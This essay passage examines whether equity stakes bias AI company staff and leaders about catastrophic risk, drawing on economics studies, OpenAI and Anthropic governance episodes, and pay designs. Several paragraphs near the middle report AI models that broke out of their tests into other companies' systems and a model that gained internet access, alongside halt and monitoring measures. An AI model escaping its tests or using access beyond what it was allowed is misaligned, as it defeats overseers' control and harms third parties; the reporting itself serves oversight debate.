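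Later experiments have produced mixed results on how serious the problem is. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms restrain advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure tends to work in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

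Concern for reputation discourages false claims only if someone eventually checks them. If an AI company declares a model safe and it then deletes a customer's files, the customer can go elsewhere. A company that reports a 3% risk of extinction as 0.3% will probably never be corrected, because extinction is unlikely at either level of risk.

These experiments show how a stake changes what people tell others. They show little about whether a stake keeps people silent, because the advisers stood to gain by exaggerating and risked nothing by being honest. William Saunders and others who left OpenAI faced losing equity they had already earned, and no experiment has reproduced that threat.

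In the laboratory, advisers with a conflict of interest gave worse advice than those without one, whether or not clients knew about the conflict, so the evidence doesn't mean that AI companies should hide their employees' holdings. A regulator who reads in Anthropic's filing that the people vouching for a model own billions of dollars of stock should discount their assurances, but will probably discount them too little.

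### What finance managers did with their own homes

Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known the loans were bad. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this suspicion in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking up every home bought or sold by 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business, whom they chose from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference. A manager who expected house prices to crash should at least have avoided buying a second home.

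Cheng and colleagues compared them with 400 analysts who worked at similar firms but followed other industries, and with 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The table shows how often people who already owned a home bought another or moved to a more expensive one.

| Purchases per 100 homeowners | Mortgage-securities managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
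| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more than either group in all three years, although only the 2005 gap with the analysts is too large to attribute to chance. The gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than in New York. Buying and selling homes over the next decade, rather than keeping the ones they owned in 2000, cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did about six points worse than those at firms that invested in them, even though the issuers were better placed to know what was in the loans.

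These purchases are hard to reconcile with the theory that the managers saw the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. They seem to have believed in the housing market enough to put their own savings into it. That fits Saunders's expectation that the first AI catastrophe will be caused by someone who misjudged the risk or did not believe in it.

The purchases don't show why the managers were wrong. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, but people who distrusted house prices may also have stayed out of the mortgage business (a selection effect). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. They also couldn't see whether any managers had bet against housing in some other way, though this was difficult at the time.

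Unlike these managers, many AI builders say openly that a catastrophe is possible. Their private decisions would still be a useful check on their words, but harder to interpret. A researcher who stops saving for retirement might expect everyone to be dead by 2035, or AI to make everyone so rich that savings are pointless.

### Newly discovered hazards and a change in accounting

Even someone who judges a danger correctly may accept more of it if the rewards are large enough. Pay studies test this, but comparing companies that pay in options with companies that don't would be misleading, because a board may grant options when it already wants a bold strategy. Economists have therefore looked for changes that nobody at the company chose.

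*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) uses the US government's list of substances that cause cancer. When a chemical is added to the list, companies whose workers have already been handling it suddenly face possible lawsuits and new regulation, with a typical liability of about 5% of the company's assets. The study compares 143 companies in affected industries between 1985 and 2004 with 341 others. The boards had set their chief executives' pay before the chemical was listed, so the new danger can't have influenced it.

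Companies usually respond to such a shock by making themselves financially safer, but chief executives whose options gained most from a volatile share price did less of this. They built up less cash, cut research spending less, and were less likely to buy businesses in unrelated industries, which is a common way to spread risk. Share prices became more volatile across the affected companies, and the increase was about 50% larger where the chief executive's gain from volatility was one standard deviation above average. Chief executives whose wealth depended more on the level of the share price reduced debt and saved cash more aggressively.

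On this evidence, the form of equity matters as much as the amount. Most options held by Anthropic's staff have such low exercise prices that they behave like ordinary shares, which should make their holders more careful about risks to the company.

Gormley and colleagues judged these executives' caution by their companies' cash, debt, research and acquisitions, and didn't measure whether anyone protected the workers who had been breathing the chemical. The executives also protected their own money, cashing in about $2 million more of their options in the year of the listing than executives elsewhere did. An AI executive who was cautious in the same way might build up cash and sell some shares but still release a risky model.

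A 2005 change in American accounting rules gave economists a different way to test whether stock options encourage risk-taking. Until then, companies could usually grant options without recording any cost, as long as the exercise price was no lower than the current share price. The new rule made them record what the options were worth. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, found that options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Companies replaced them largely with restricted stock and bonuses, so executives still gained when the share price rose but much less from volatility. If options had been encouraging risk-taking, companies should have become safer, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign that they did.

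### Why the pay studies disagree

In the first study, executives had to decide how hard to fight a new danger, while in the second the dangers stayed the same and only pay changed. An executive whose options weaken his response to a sudden threat might still have no reason to remake a stable company just because his next grant is smaller. He would also still have his old options. At the companies in the carcinogen study, boards quickly made new grants less sensitive to risk, but three years later the options and shares that chief executives had held before the listing still accounted for almost half of their gain from volatility.

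The accounting rule is also a weaker experiment. Gormley and colleagues point out that companies had debated it for years, that more than a hundred had voluntarily adopted the new method by 2002, and that it applied to all companies at once, leaving no unaffected ones for comparison.

How researchers measure risk matters too. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, studied the same rule but estimated risk from the mix of businesses each company ran, because share-price volatility rises and falls with the whole market. On this measure, risk at the companies that had relied most on options fell by about 8% compared with the rest. These companies invested as much as before, but they opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones. Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, found that oil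 and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options protected themselves much more against price swings after the change.

Shue and Townsend, in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, used multi-year option plans instead of the accounting rule. Some companies fix their option grants for several years at a time, so the size of a grant can jump just because one plan has ended and another has begun. A 10% increase in new options made the share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, mainly because the companies borrowed more.

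The studies together make it likely that options lead executives to take more risk, and that Hayes and colleagues missed an effect that better measures can detect. But these risks are financial. Borrowing more endangers a company's lenders and shareholders, who agreed to deal with it. None of the studies looked at whether options make executives more willing to sell a dangerous product, which is closer to the decision an AI company faces. Protecting shareholders' money can also be quite different from protecting the public. Carline and colleagues even regard the shift to safer businesses as harmful, because those businesses had poorer prospects.

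### Bank chiefs with fortunes of their own at risk

Defenders of AI builders often say the builders have as much to lose as anyone. Bank chiefs had a great deal to lose in 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the heads of 95 American banks at the end of 2006. The median chief held $35.6 million in his own bank's shares and options, about eight times his annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion.

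Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each bank chief executive's stake by how many dollars the executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse in the crisis, though they should have done better if large stakes had made the executives careful. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share-price return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose chief executives had more option-like pay or bigger cash bonuses did no worse than the others, once the researchers had allowed for differences such as bank size.

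The chiefs also lost their own money when their banks' shares fell. The average chief lost $31.5 million on his shares and the median chief $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of the shares they held at the end of 2006, and a search found no contracts protecting them against a fall. Like the mortgage managers' house purchases, this suggests that they hadn't seen the danger. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chiefs took risks that looked profitable for shareholders, including themselves, and turned out badly.

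The bank executives' losses don't prove that the risks were a bad bet for them personally. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that executives had received large sums from bonuses and share sales. A chief executive who had taken out $50 million over the previous decade and then lost $30 million would still have been $20 million ahead. The link between large stakes and bad results could also arise because executives who are unusually confident in their banks both keep more shares and run the banks more aggressively. With 95 banks and a single crisis, the researchers couldn't rule this out.

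The result seems to contradict the carcinogen study, where executives with more at stake in the share price were more careful. But those executives were reacting to a danger the government had just officially listed, and nobody had done the same for mortgage securities. A large stake may make people work hard to avoid dangers they recognise without helping them recognise new ones, and it may even make new ones harder to recognise.

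If so, it matters little that Anthropic's co-founders have kept nearly all their shares. This shows that they expect the company to do well, as the bank chiefs expected of their banks, but not that they are right about the risks.

### How AI could be different

These findings may not apply to AI builders, because nobody in these studies could die of a mistake. The participants in the lawsuit experiment lost a few dollars, and the median bank chief lost $5 million. An executive who thinks a launch might kill her children has a stronger reason to check her own thinking than the bankers did. She may also have joined the industry because she was afraid of the technology, whereas people didn't go into mortgage securities to prevent a housing crash. And while the mortgage managers didn't see the danger, Dario Amodei's public estimate of the risk of extinction is high enough to suggest that he does.

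AI builders' stakes are also far outside the range anyone has studied. In early December 2026 the average Anthropic employee's equity award was worth more than the median bank chief's stake in 2006, and Amodei's shares were worth nearly 800 times that stake. An effect economists have measured among ordinary executives might be much stronger at that level, or it might vanish because another billion would not change the owner's life.

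The fear of death is a good reason to expect AI builders to be less willing than bankers to run a risk they recognise, but a weaker reason to expect them to recognise it. Someone who fears AI in general won't be afraid of the next model if she has persuaded herself that it is safe. In the lawsuit experiment, both sides accepted that there had been an accident and disagreed only about what the claim was worth. An AI company's leaders could likewise agree that superintelligence might kill everyone and still be biased about narrower questions, such as whether a strange test result matters or how close a rival is.

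The most worrying difference between AI and the other fields is in the feedback builders get. In the other fields, mistakes eventually came to light. When house prices fell, the banks' losses appeared in their accounts, and the survivors could learn from them. Smaller AI failures will give builders some of the same feedback, but a company could handle a hundred of them well and still be wrong about the one that nobody survives. The companies in the carcinogen study didn't respond to early scientific suspicions about the chemicals they used. They acted only after the government had added a chemical to its list, when their workers had already been exposed.

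## Decisions taken by people with stakes at AI companies

Very few builders have had to choose publicly between a large sum of money and acting on their view of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, faced that choice when he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, and later wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Under logarithmic utility, losing that much is as bad as halving the family's wealth almost three times.

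He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he had no particular secret to reveal and admitted that he wasn't sure yet what he would say. He also didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. The confidentiality terms he accepted on joining still applied, so he was free to give his opinion but not to publish confidential information. He may have hoped for respect among people who worry about AI, and he went on to lead the AI Futures Project, but neither obviously made up for the money.

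### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff at start-ups often accept lower salaries in return for equity, and think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. A California employment lawyer told the news site Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. After Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the threat and said he "did not know this was happening" but should have.

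Leaked documents soon cast doubt on Altman's claim that he hadn't known about the threat to former employees' equity. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers that put this equity at risk. One document, from April 2023, set up the holding company for staff equity and gave it very broad powers over what former employees owned. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign such a document without reading every clause. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a departing employee only had to believe that it might.

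About a week after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo had given up the money believing he would never get it back, so the reversal doesn't change how much he was willing to lose.

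OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements are the best evidence that an AI company has used equity to buy silence. They don't show that OpenAI was trying to hide a danger, because many employers dislike criticism from former staff, and the ban covered minor workplace complaints as well as warnings about superintelligence. But it did bar safety researchers who signed from giving such warnings.

Anthropic has faced a milder accusation. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a critic's claim, based partly on former employees' accounts, that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the outcry over OpenAI's. Severance is extra money offered to departing employees, so refusing it is easier than giving up pay they have already earned.

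Most other departures from OpenAI over safety are harder to interpret than Kokotajlo's. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the previous several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Jan Leike, who had co-led the main team on controlling future systems, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, trading a stake in one AI company for a stake in another. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left in late 2024 after four years and said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). By then OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to vested equity. An employee who resigns after four years gives up future grants but can keep what has vested, so the resignation alone reveals little about how much money they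 would be willing to give up.

### Two people who agreed about the danger

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up all of it. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. If his grant vested evenly over four years, he could have waited until November, just before the company's listing, and made the same protest while keeping an eighth of it.

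His post had already reached more than 100 million people when Mills reported what he had given up, so the sacrifice can't explain the attention. This weakens the suspicion that he was trading money for fame. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, and he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A slowdown would probably reduce the value of his shares, so he was arguing against his own remaining financial interest.

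The OpenAI shares may also have made it easier to leave. A researcher with savings from a previous job can afford to give up a grant, while one whose whole fortune depends on her current employer may feel that she can't. Equity might therefore make builders freer to speak if nobody can take it back, though it makes them less free when they could lose it.

Coxon's complaint was mostly about competition. As Stanciuc explains, he thought the safety work at both companies was real but too weak for the pressure it was under, and that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry"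 and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. If Hubinger is paid like most of his colleagues, he had a financial reason to stay. He also had an unselfish reason, since his job is to reduce the danger and he may think nobody outside the company could do it as well.

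His candour is harder to explain by financial interest. He wrote this about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and a shareholder worried about the price would surely have kept it to himself. The two men worked at the same company and agreed about the risk, but made opposite choices about whether to stay. Nobody has published what Hubinger owns, so outsiders can't tell whether the size of their stakes affected those choices.

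### The letter for Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him owned no equity in the company. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. OpenAI reinstated Altman five days after his removal.

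Many of those who signed stood to make a lot of money very soon. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the staff had left and the company had collapsed, the sale would almost certainly have failed too. Employees who planned to sell therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him.

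But employees had other reasons to sign. The board had removed a popular leader with almost no warning and little explanation. In the letter, employees accused the directors of being incapable of overseeing OpenAI, and of having told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Someone with no shares could have found that alarming too. Colleagues were also watching the list of names grow and could easily have noticed a missing one. Even Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had voted with the other three directors for the dismissal, signed and said he regretted his part in it.

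Microsoft's offer slightly weakens the financial explanation. Microsoft promised jobs to anyone who left OpenAI and said it would match their pay, so a new employee with few vested shares might have lost almost nothing by moving. But longer-serving employees with very valuable OpenAI stock could hardly count on Microsoft to replace it.

The high turnout makes it hard to separate these motives. Suppose half of the 770 employees had shares to sell. Even if all 385 of them signed, at least 315 of the other 385 must have signed too. The pending sale can't have been the direct reason those 315 signed, although they may have hoped to sell shares later. A list of who signed first, matched to what each person could have sold, would be much more informative than the total.

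The letter would be weak evidence about tolerance for catastrophic risk even if everyone who signed it did so for money. The board hadn't told staff that Altman was about to release something dangerous, so staff were choosing between two groups of leaders in an emergency, not between their shares and the world's safety. The letter does show that employees can overturn a decision by directors who have no equity, which matters for any plan that relies on such directors.

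### A promise dropped and a pause taken

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). In October Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic's example pushes other companies to be safer and is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

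Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

Anthropic's leaders had a great deal to lose from a pause, and the company gave the two Amodeis new options and stock units the same month it changed the policy. But the founders already owned large stakes when they made the commitment. By 2026 their shares were worth far more, their rivals were stronger, and the company's models were closer to the level at which it might have to stop under the commitment. These changes happened together, and each gave Anthropic a reason to abandon the commitment.

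Amodei's defence resembles the reasoning in Tan's model, where a player who is sure that a rival will deploy gains nothing by holding back. The defence would be more convincing if Anthropic had been struggling. By July its models led most independent benchmarks and it was "arguably the strongest" of the AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), yet it didn't restore the promise. Instead, it asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" development across the industry, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported in June. Anthropic may have expected rivals to catch up within a year. It may also have preferred an industry-wide slowdown because, as the leader, it would lose less from one than from a promise that bound no other company.

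Amodei listed other decisions from the previous year that he said had been commercially expensive. They included strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. That gift reduced the value of his own holding by about $1 billion at the offer price, if Anthropic issued new shares for it. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. The list still suggests that people with billions at stake don't always choose whatever raises the share price.

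OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was a costly choice in the opposite direction from Anthropic's February decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks.

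The pause was short, at eleven days, and came at a convenient time for OpenAI. The company had released Astra on 3 September, so it had a new product to sell while work on the next one stopped, and it had no publicly traded shares that could fall. It also had a strong commercial reason to pause. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken out of their tests and into other companies' systems that summer, and that both companies had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Another escape could have brought lawsuits or new laws, so a board that cared only about profit might well have ordered the same pause.

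The pause is therefore good evidence that builders will stop for a failure they can see and know how to fix. This is consistent with the carcinogen study, in which executives with a lot at stake became more careful once the government had named the danger. The pause is much weaker evidence that builders would stop for a danger that their own staff disagreed about and that nobody knew how to fix.

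Anthropic's reaction to its own break-ins may be an example of motivated reasoning. In a letter to Congress, it said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning a mistake in how the tests were set up, rather than a sign that the model had bad goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Motivated reasoning tends to produce innocent explanations of alarming results, but an engineer who found a badly configured test might honestly believe the same explanation.

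These decisions don't show that Altman, who reportedly has no shares in OpenAI, is more cautious than Amodei, whose stake in Anthropic is worth billions of dollars. Anthropic withdrew a promise about the future, while OpenAI stopped work after an accident. Anthropic also paused evaluations that summer. Altman doesn't decide alone, and Greg Brockman and thousands of staff at OpenAI do own equity.

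### The dispute over Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's February decision drew criticism in November. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

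The statement's signatories include both Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories all saw a threat in any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). This is an accusation of motivated reasoning, and the suspected motive is power more than money. But the statement offers no evidence about anyone's private thinking, and the conduct it describes could also come from a sincere belief that somebody worse would otherwise win.

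Some of the accusers have stakes too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that anyone can download, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Both might gain if customers and legislators trusted Anthropic less. That doesn't make their criticism wrong, and most signatories, such as the mathematicians and philosophers, have no obvious commercial interest.

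In October, Amodei had already answered several of the same charges in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. The table uses Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic buys enormous computing power and spends much of it on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before he called for a slowdown |
| It dropped its commitments to pause alone | The company needed flexibility |
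| It played down the break-ins in its letter to Congress | The company could have handled this better |
| It drafted a bill that would override some state laws | The company could have handled this better too |

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company more generally, saying that it wanted to create a "race to the top on safety" and had stayed true to its vision. Neither reply addresses whether a personal stake affects what the founders consider flexible, ordinary or safe.

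About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing (Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026)), and Coxon spoke to them. Adler, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". They could believe this because of the company's skill as much as its conduct, since whoever builds the most capable systems is also the most likely to build the first disastrous one.

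Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic also told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to keep its culture of caution as it grew. Most early staff came from the AI safety community. A company that expands to more than 5,000 people has to hire from elsewhere, and recruits who join shortly before a listing may care more about the shares. If the culture has weakened, this change in who joins may be the reason.

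### Those who stayed quiet

Newspapers write more often about employees who give up a fortune than about those who keep one. Suppose that 100 people leave a company with serious worries, and the company tells each of them that they will lose their vested equity if they criticize it. If 95 sign an agreement not to criticize the company and say nothing, the public will hear from only five. It would hear from the same five if the other 95 had no worries. OpenAI knows how many former employees signed its agreements, but even with that number, no one could tell how many of them had something to say.

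The staff statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, gives a rough idea of how cautious employees are about being identified. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names. The statement was mild, and Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed it openly, so the anonymous signatories weren't defying their leaders. Some may simply value their privacy, but a larger share of signatories would probably withhold their names if they disagreed with their leaders.

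About 10% of Anthropic's employees and 8% of OpenAI's had signed the appeal to the government by that date, while more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter for Altman's return. The 2023 letter had a deadline and a simple demand, and everyone who ignored it might have lost their employer. The later appeal was general and threatened no one's equity, so fear for the share price is a poor explanation for its low turnout. These differences weaken the inference a critic might draw that builders act together to save their shares and not to slow down AI.

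Nobody can test how these people would have decided without their stakes. The closest case is OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, when its staff owned no shares in it, but Brockman's private notes from 2017 show that the hope of a fortune was present even then.

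## Changing pay, ownership and control inside companies

A company can decide how much its staff gain from a launch, when they receive it, and whether people without shares can overrule them, though no change to pay will remove every financial motive.

### Cash for the people who judge safety

In the 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies stop giving equity to anyone who judges whether a model is safe. An evaluator paid in cash would not lose money if her warning lowered the company's share price.

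Cost is no longer a serious objection to replacing the equity of staff who evaluate risks. Some readers doubted that companies could afford it. One estimated that replacing the equity of a thousand mid-level engineers and researchers at a leading company would cost about $600 million a year, assuming each earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. On those figures, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million a year, or $75 million if each would otherwise have received OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock. By comparison, Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in its listing.

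The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a better argument for paying evaluators in equity. An evaluator with equity stands to lose money by raising the alarm, which shows her colleagues that she means it. If the company pays her like everyone else, they are also more likely to see her as one of them and respect a decision that costs them money. Scholl replied that a company should respond to the estimated risk, ideally under rules it has set in advance, and that if the response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, the company's system for managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect companies to have a system that worked. He still favoured cash, because he wasn't confident that every evaluator was incorruptible.

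Greenblatt's objection has to be weighed against the warnings that equity prevents. If owning shares halves the chance that an evaluator speaks up, each warning must be twice as persuasive to do the same good. For example, colleagues who would act on half the warnings from an evaluator paid in cash would have to act on every warning from one with shares. Warning against one's own financial interest also adds credibility mainly inside the company. Outsiders struggle to tell which statements help the share price, and many assume that even talk of extinction is good for business, so they have more reason to trust an evaluator who owns no shares.

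An Anthropic employee with equity wrote that they had hardly ever thought about its value when arguing for something commercially costly. They thought friends, colleagues and a prestigious job distorted their judgment far more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The lawsuit experiments support that reply, because participants made biased predictions even when accuracy earned them a bonus. But the employee may be right about colleagues and status, and paying staff in cash instead of equity would not remove those influences.

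Paying an evaluator in cash also does little if she still owns shares from an earlier job or reports to executives who own billions of dollars' worth. A company would have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and its leaders often have the most influence over a launch. It should also set an evaluator's pay before she sees any test results, since the same experiments suggest that people become biased as they read the evidence.

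### Pay that arrives late or that the company can take back

A company could instead keep equity pay but delay it (deferral) or recover money already paid (clawback). Both are meant to stop an employee from profiting from a hasty release and leaving before the harm appears.

Banks have tried deferring bonuses on a large scale. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, called on banks to hold back 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. Britain later required banks to defer the bonuses of their most senior managers for seven years, and to be able to reclaim them for up to ten. In 2025 British regulators shortened the deferral period, partly to make the industry more competitive. AI companies compete even harder for staff, so a company that adopted long deferral when its rivals didn't might have trouble keeping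 its employees.

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial collapse after the country's first pay rules, but that more of their chief executives left by choice. Banks faced other new regulations in the same years, so the pay rules may explain only part of the improvement. Delaying managers' pay for longer isn't always better. In a model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, managers facing very strict deferral rules want more money in return for waiting. This makes it more expensive for a bank to reward careful risk management, so the bank rewards it less.

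Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that the company owes an employee later, such as a pension. A rising share price adds nothing to it, but the employee can lose it if the company fails. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that American banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to equity in 2006 were less likely to come close to default in the crisis. The pensions may not be the reason, because cautious boards may have chosen both the pensions and the safer business. At a company as rich as Anthropic, employees would risk losing the money only in a disaster big enough to ruin the company, so an attack that shut down a few hospitals would not affect their pensions.

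A company could tie pay to safety more directly, with a cash grant that it pays only if its systems cause no serious incident for ten years. Suppose a rushed release would raise the value of shares an engineer can sell by $100,000 and add two percentage points to the chance of a serious incident. A $5 million grant would cancel the temptation, because 2% of $5 million is $100,000. But she has to wait ten years for the money. At a discount rate of 3%, the grant would have to be $6.7 million. In general, leaving the discount aside,

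grant needed = gain from rushing / added chance of an incident

The grant therefore has to be larger when the release adds less risk. If the release raises the chance of an incident by only a tenth of a percentage point, the grant would have to be $100 million before discounting, even if the incident would be terrible.

That calculation assumes the engineer decides alone. An employee whose silence adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk would lose only $500, on average, from a $5 million grant. Her colleagues would have a reason to stop her, since they would lose their grants too. But everyone would also have a reason to argue that an incident wasn't serious, so someone outside the company would have to judge. Splitting the grant into ten yearly parts would keep some money at stake after the first incident.

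A contract like this can't deter an engineer from risking extinction by threatening to take her money, because if everyone dies she loses everything she owns, with or without a clawback clause. It can only reduce what she gains from success. In the simple model of an insider's choice, private gains from shares raised the highest acceptable risk from 20% to 50%. Pay that didn't rise with the company's success could lower it back to the outsider's level of about 20%, but the threat of forfeiture couldn't lower it further. A large payment due in ten years might make survival slightly more attractive, but so would any other promise of future income.

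Existing clawback rules are much narrower. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay if it was based on accounts that turned out to be wrong. These rules wouldn't apply to an AI disaster at a company whose accounts were accurate.

### Decision-makers without shares

Taking decisions away from shareholders doesn't change their financial incentives, but it limits their power to act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried versions of this.

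Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one was empty at the time of the October 2026 filing, and that a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist held the others. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The share never expires and gives the trustees no claim on Anthropic's profits.

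The seven co-founders control another special share, Class F, through a company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. It disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders had never held extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

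| Who holds the power | What they can do | Their financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | None, by design |
| Anthropic's founders | Cast 50.1% of general votes and usually decide the other three directors | About 1.4% of the company each |
| Anthropic's employees | Vote on a few specified matters | Options and stock units |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove every director | A 26% stake held by the foundation |
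| OpenAI's safety committee | Halt the release of a model | Indirect, as part of the foundation |

The trust's control of the board can be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would normally have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed over a launch.

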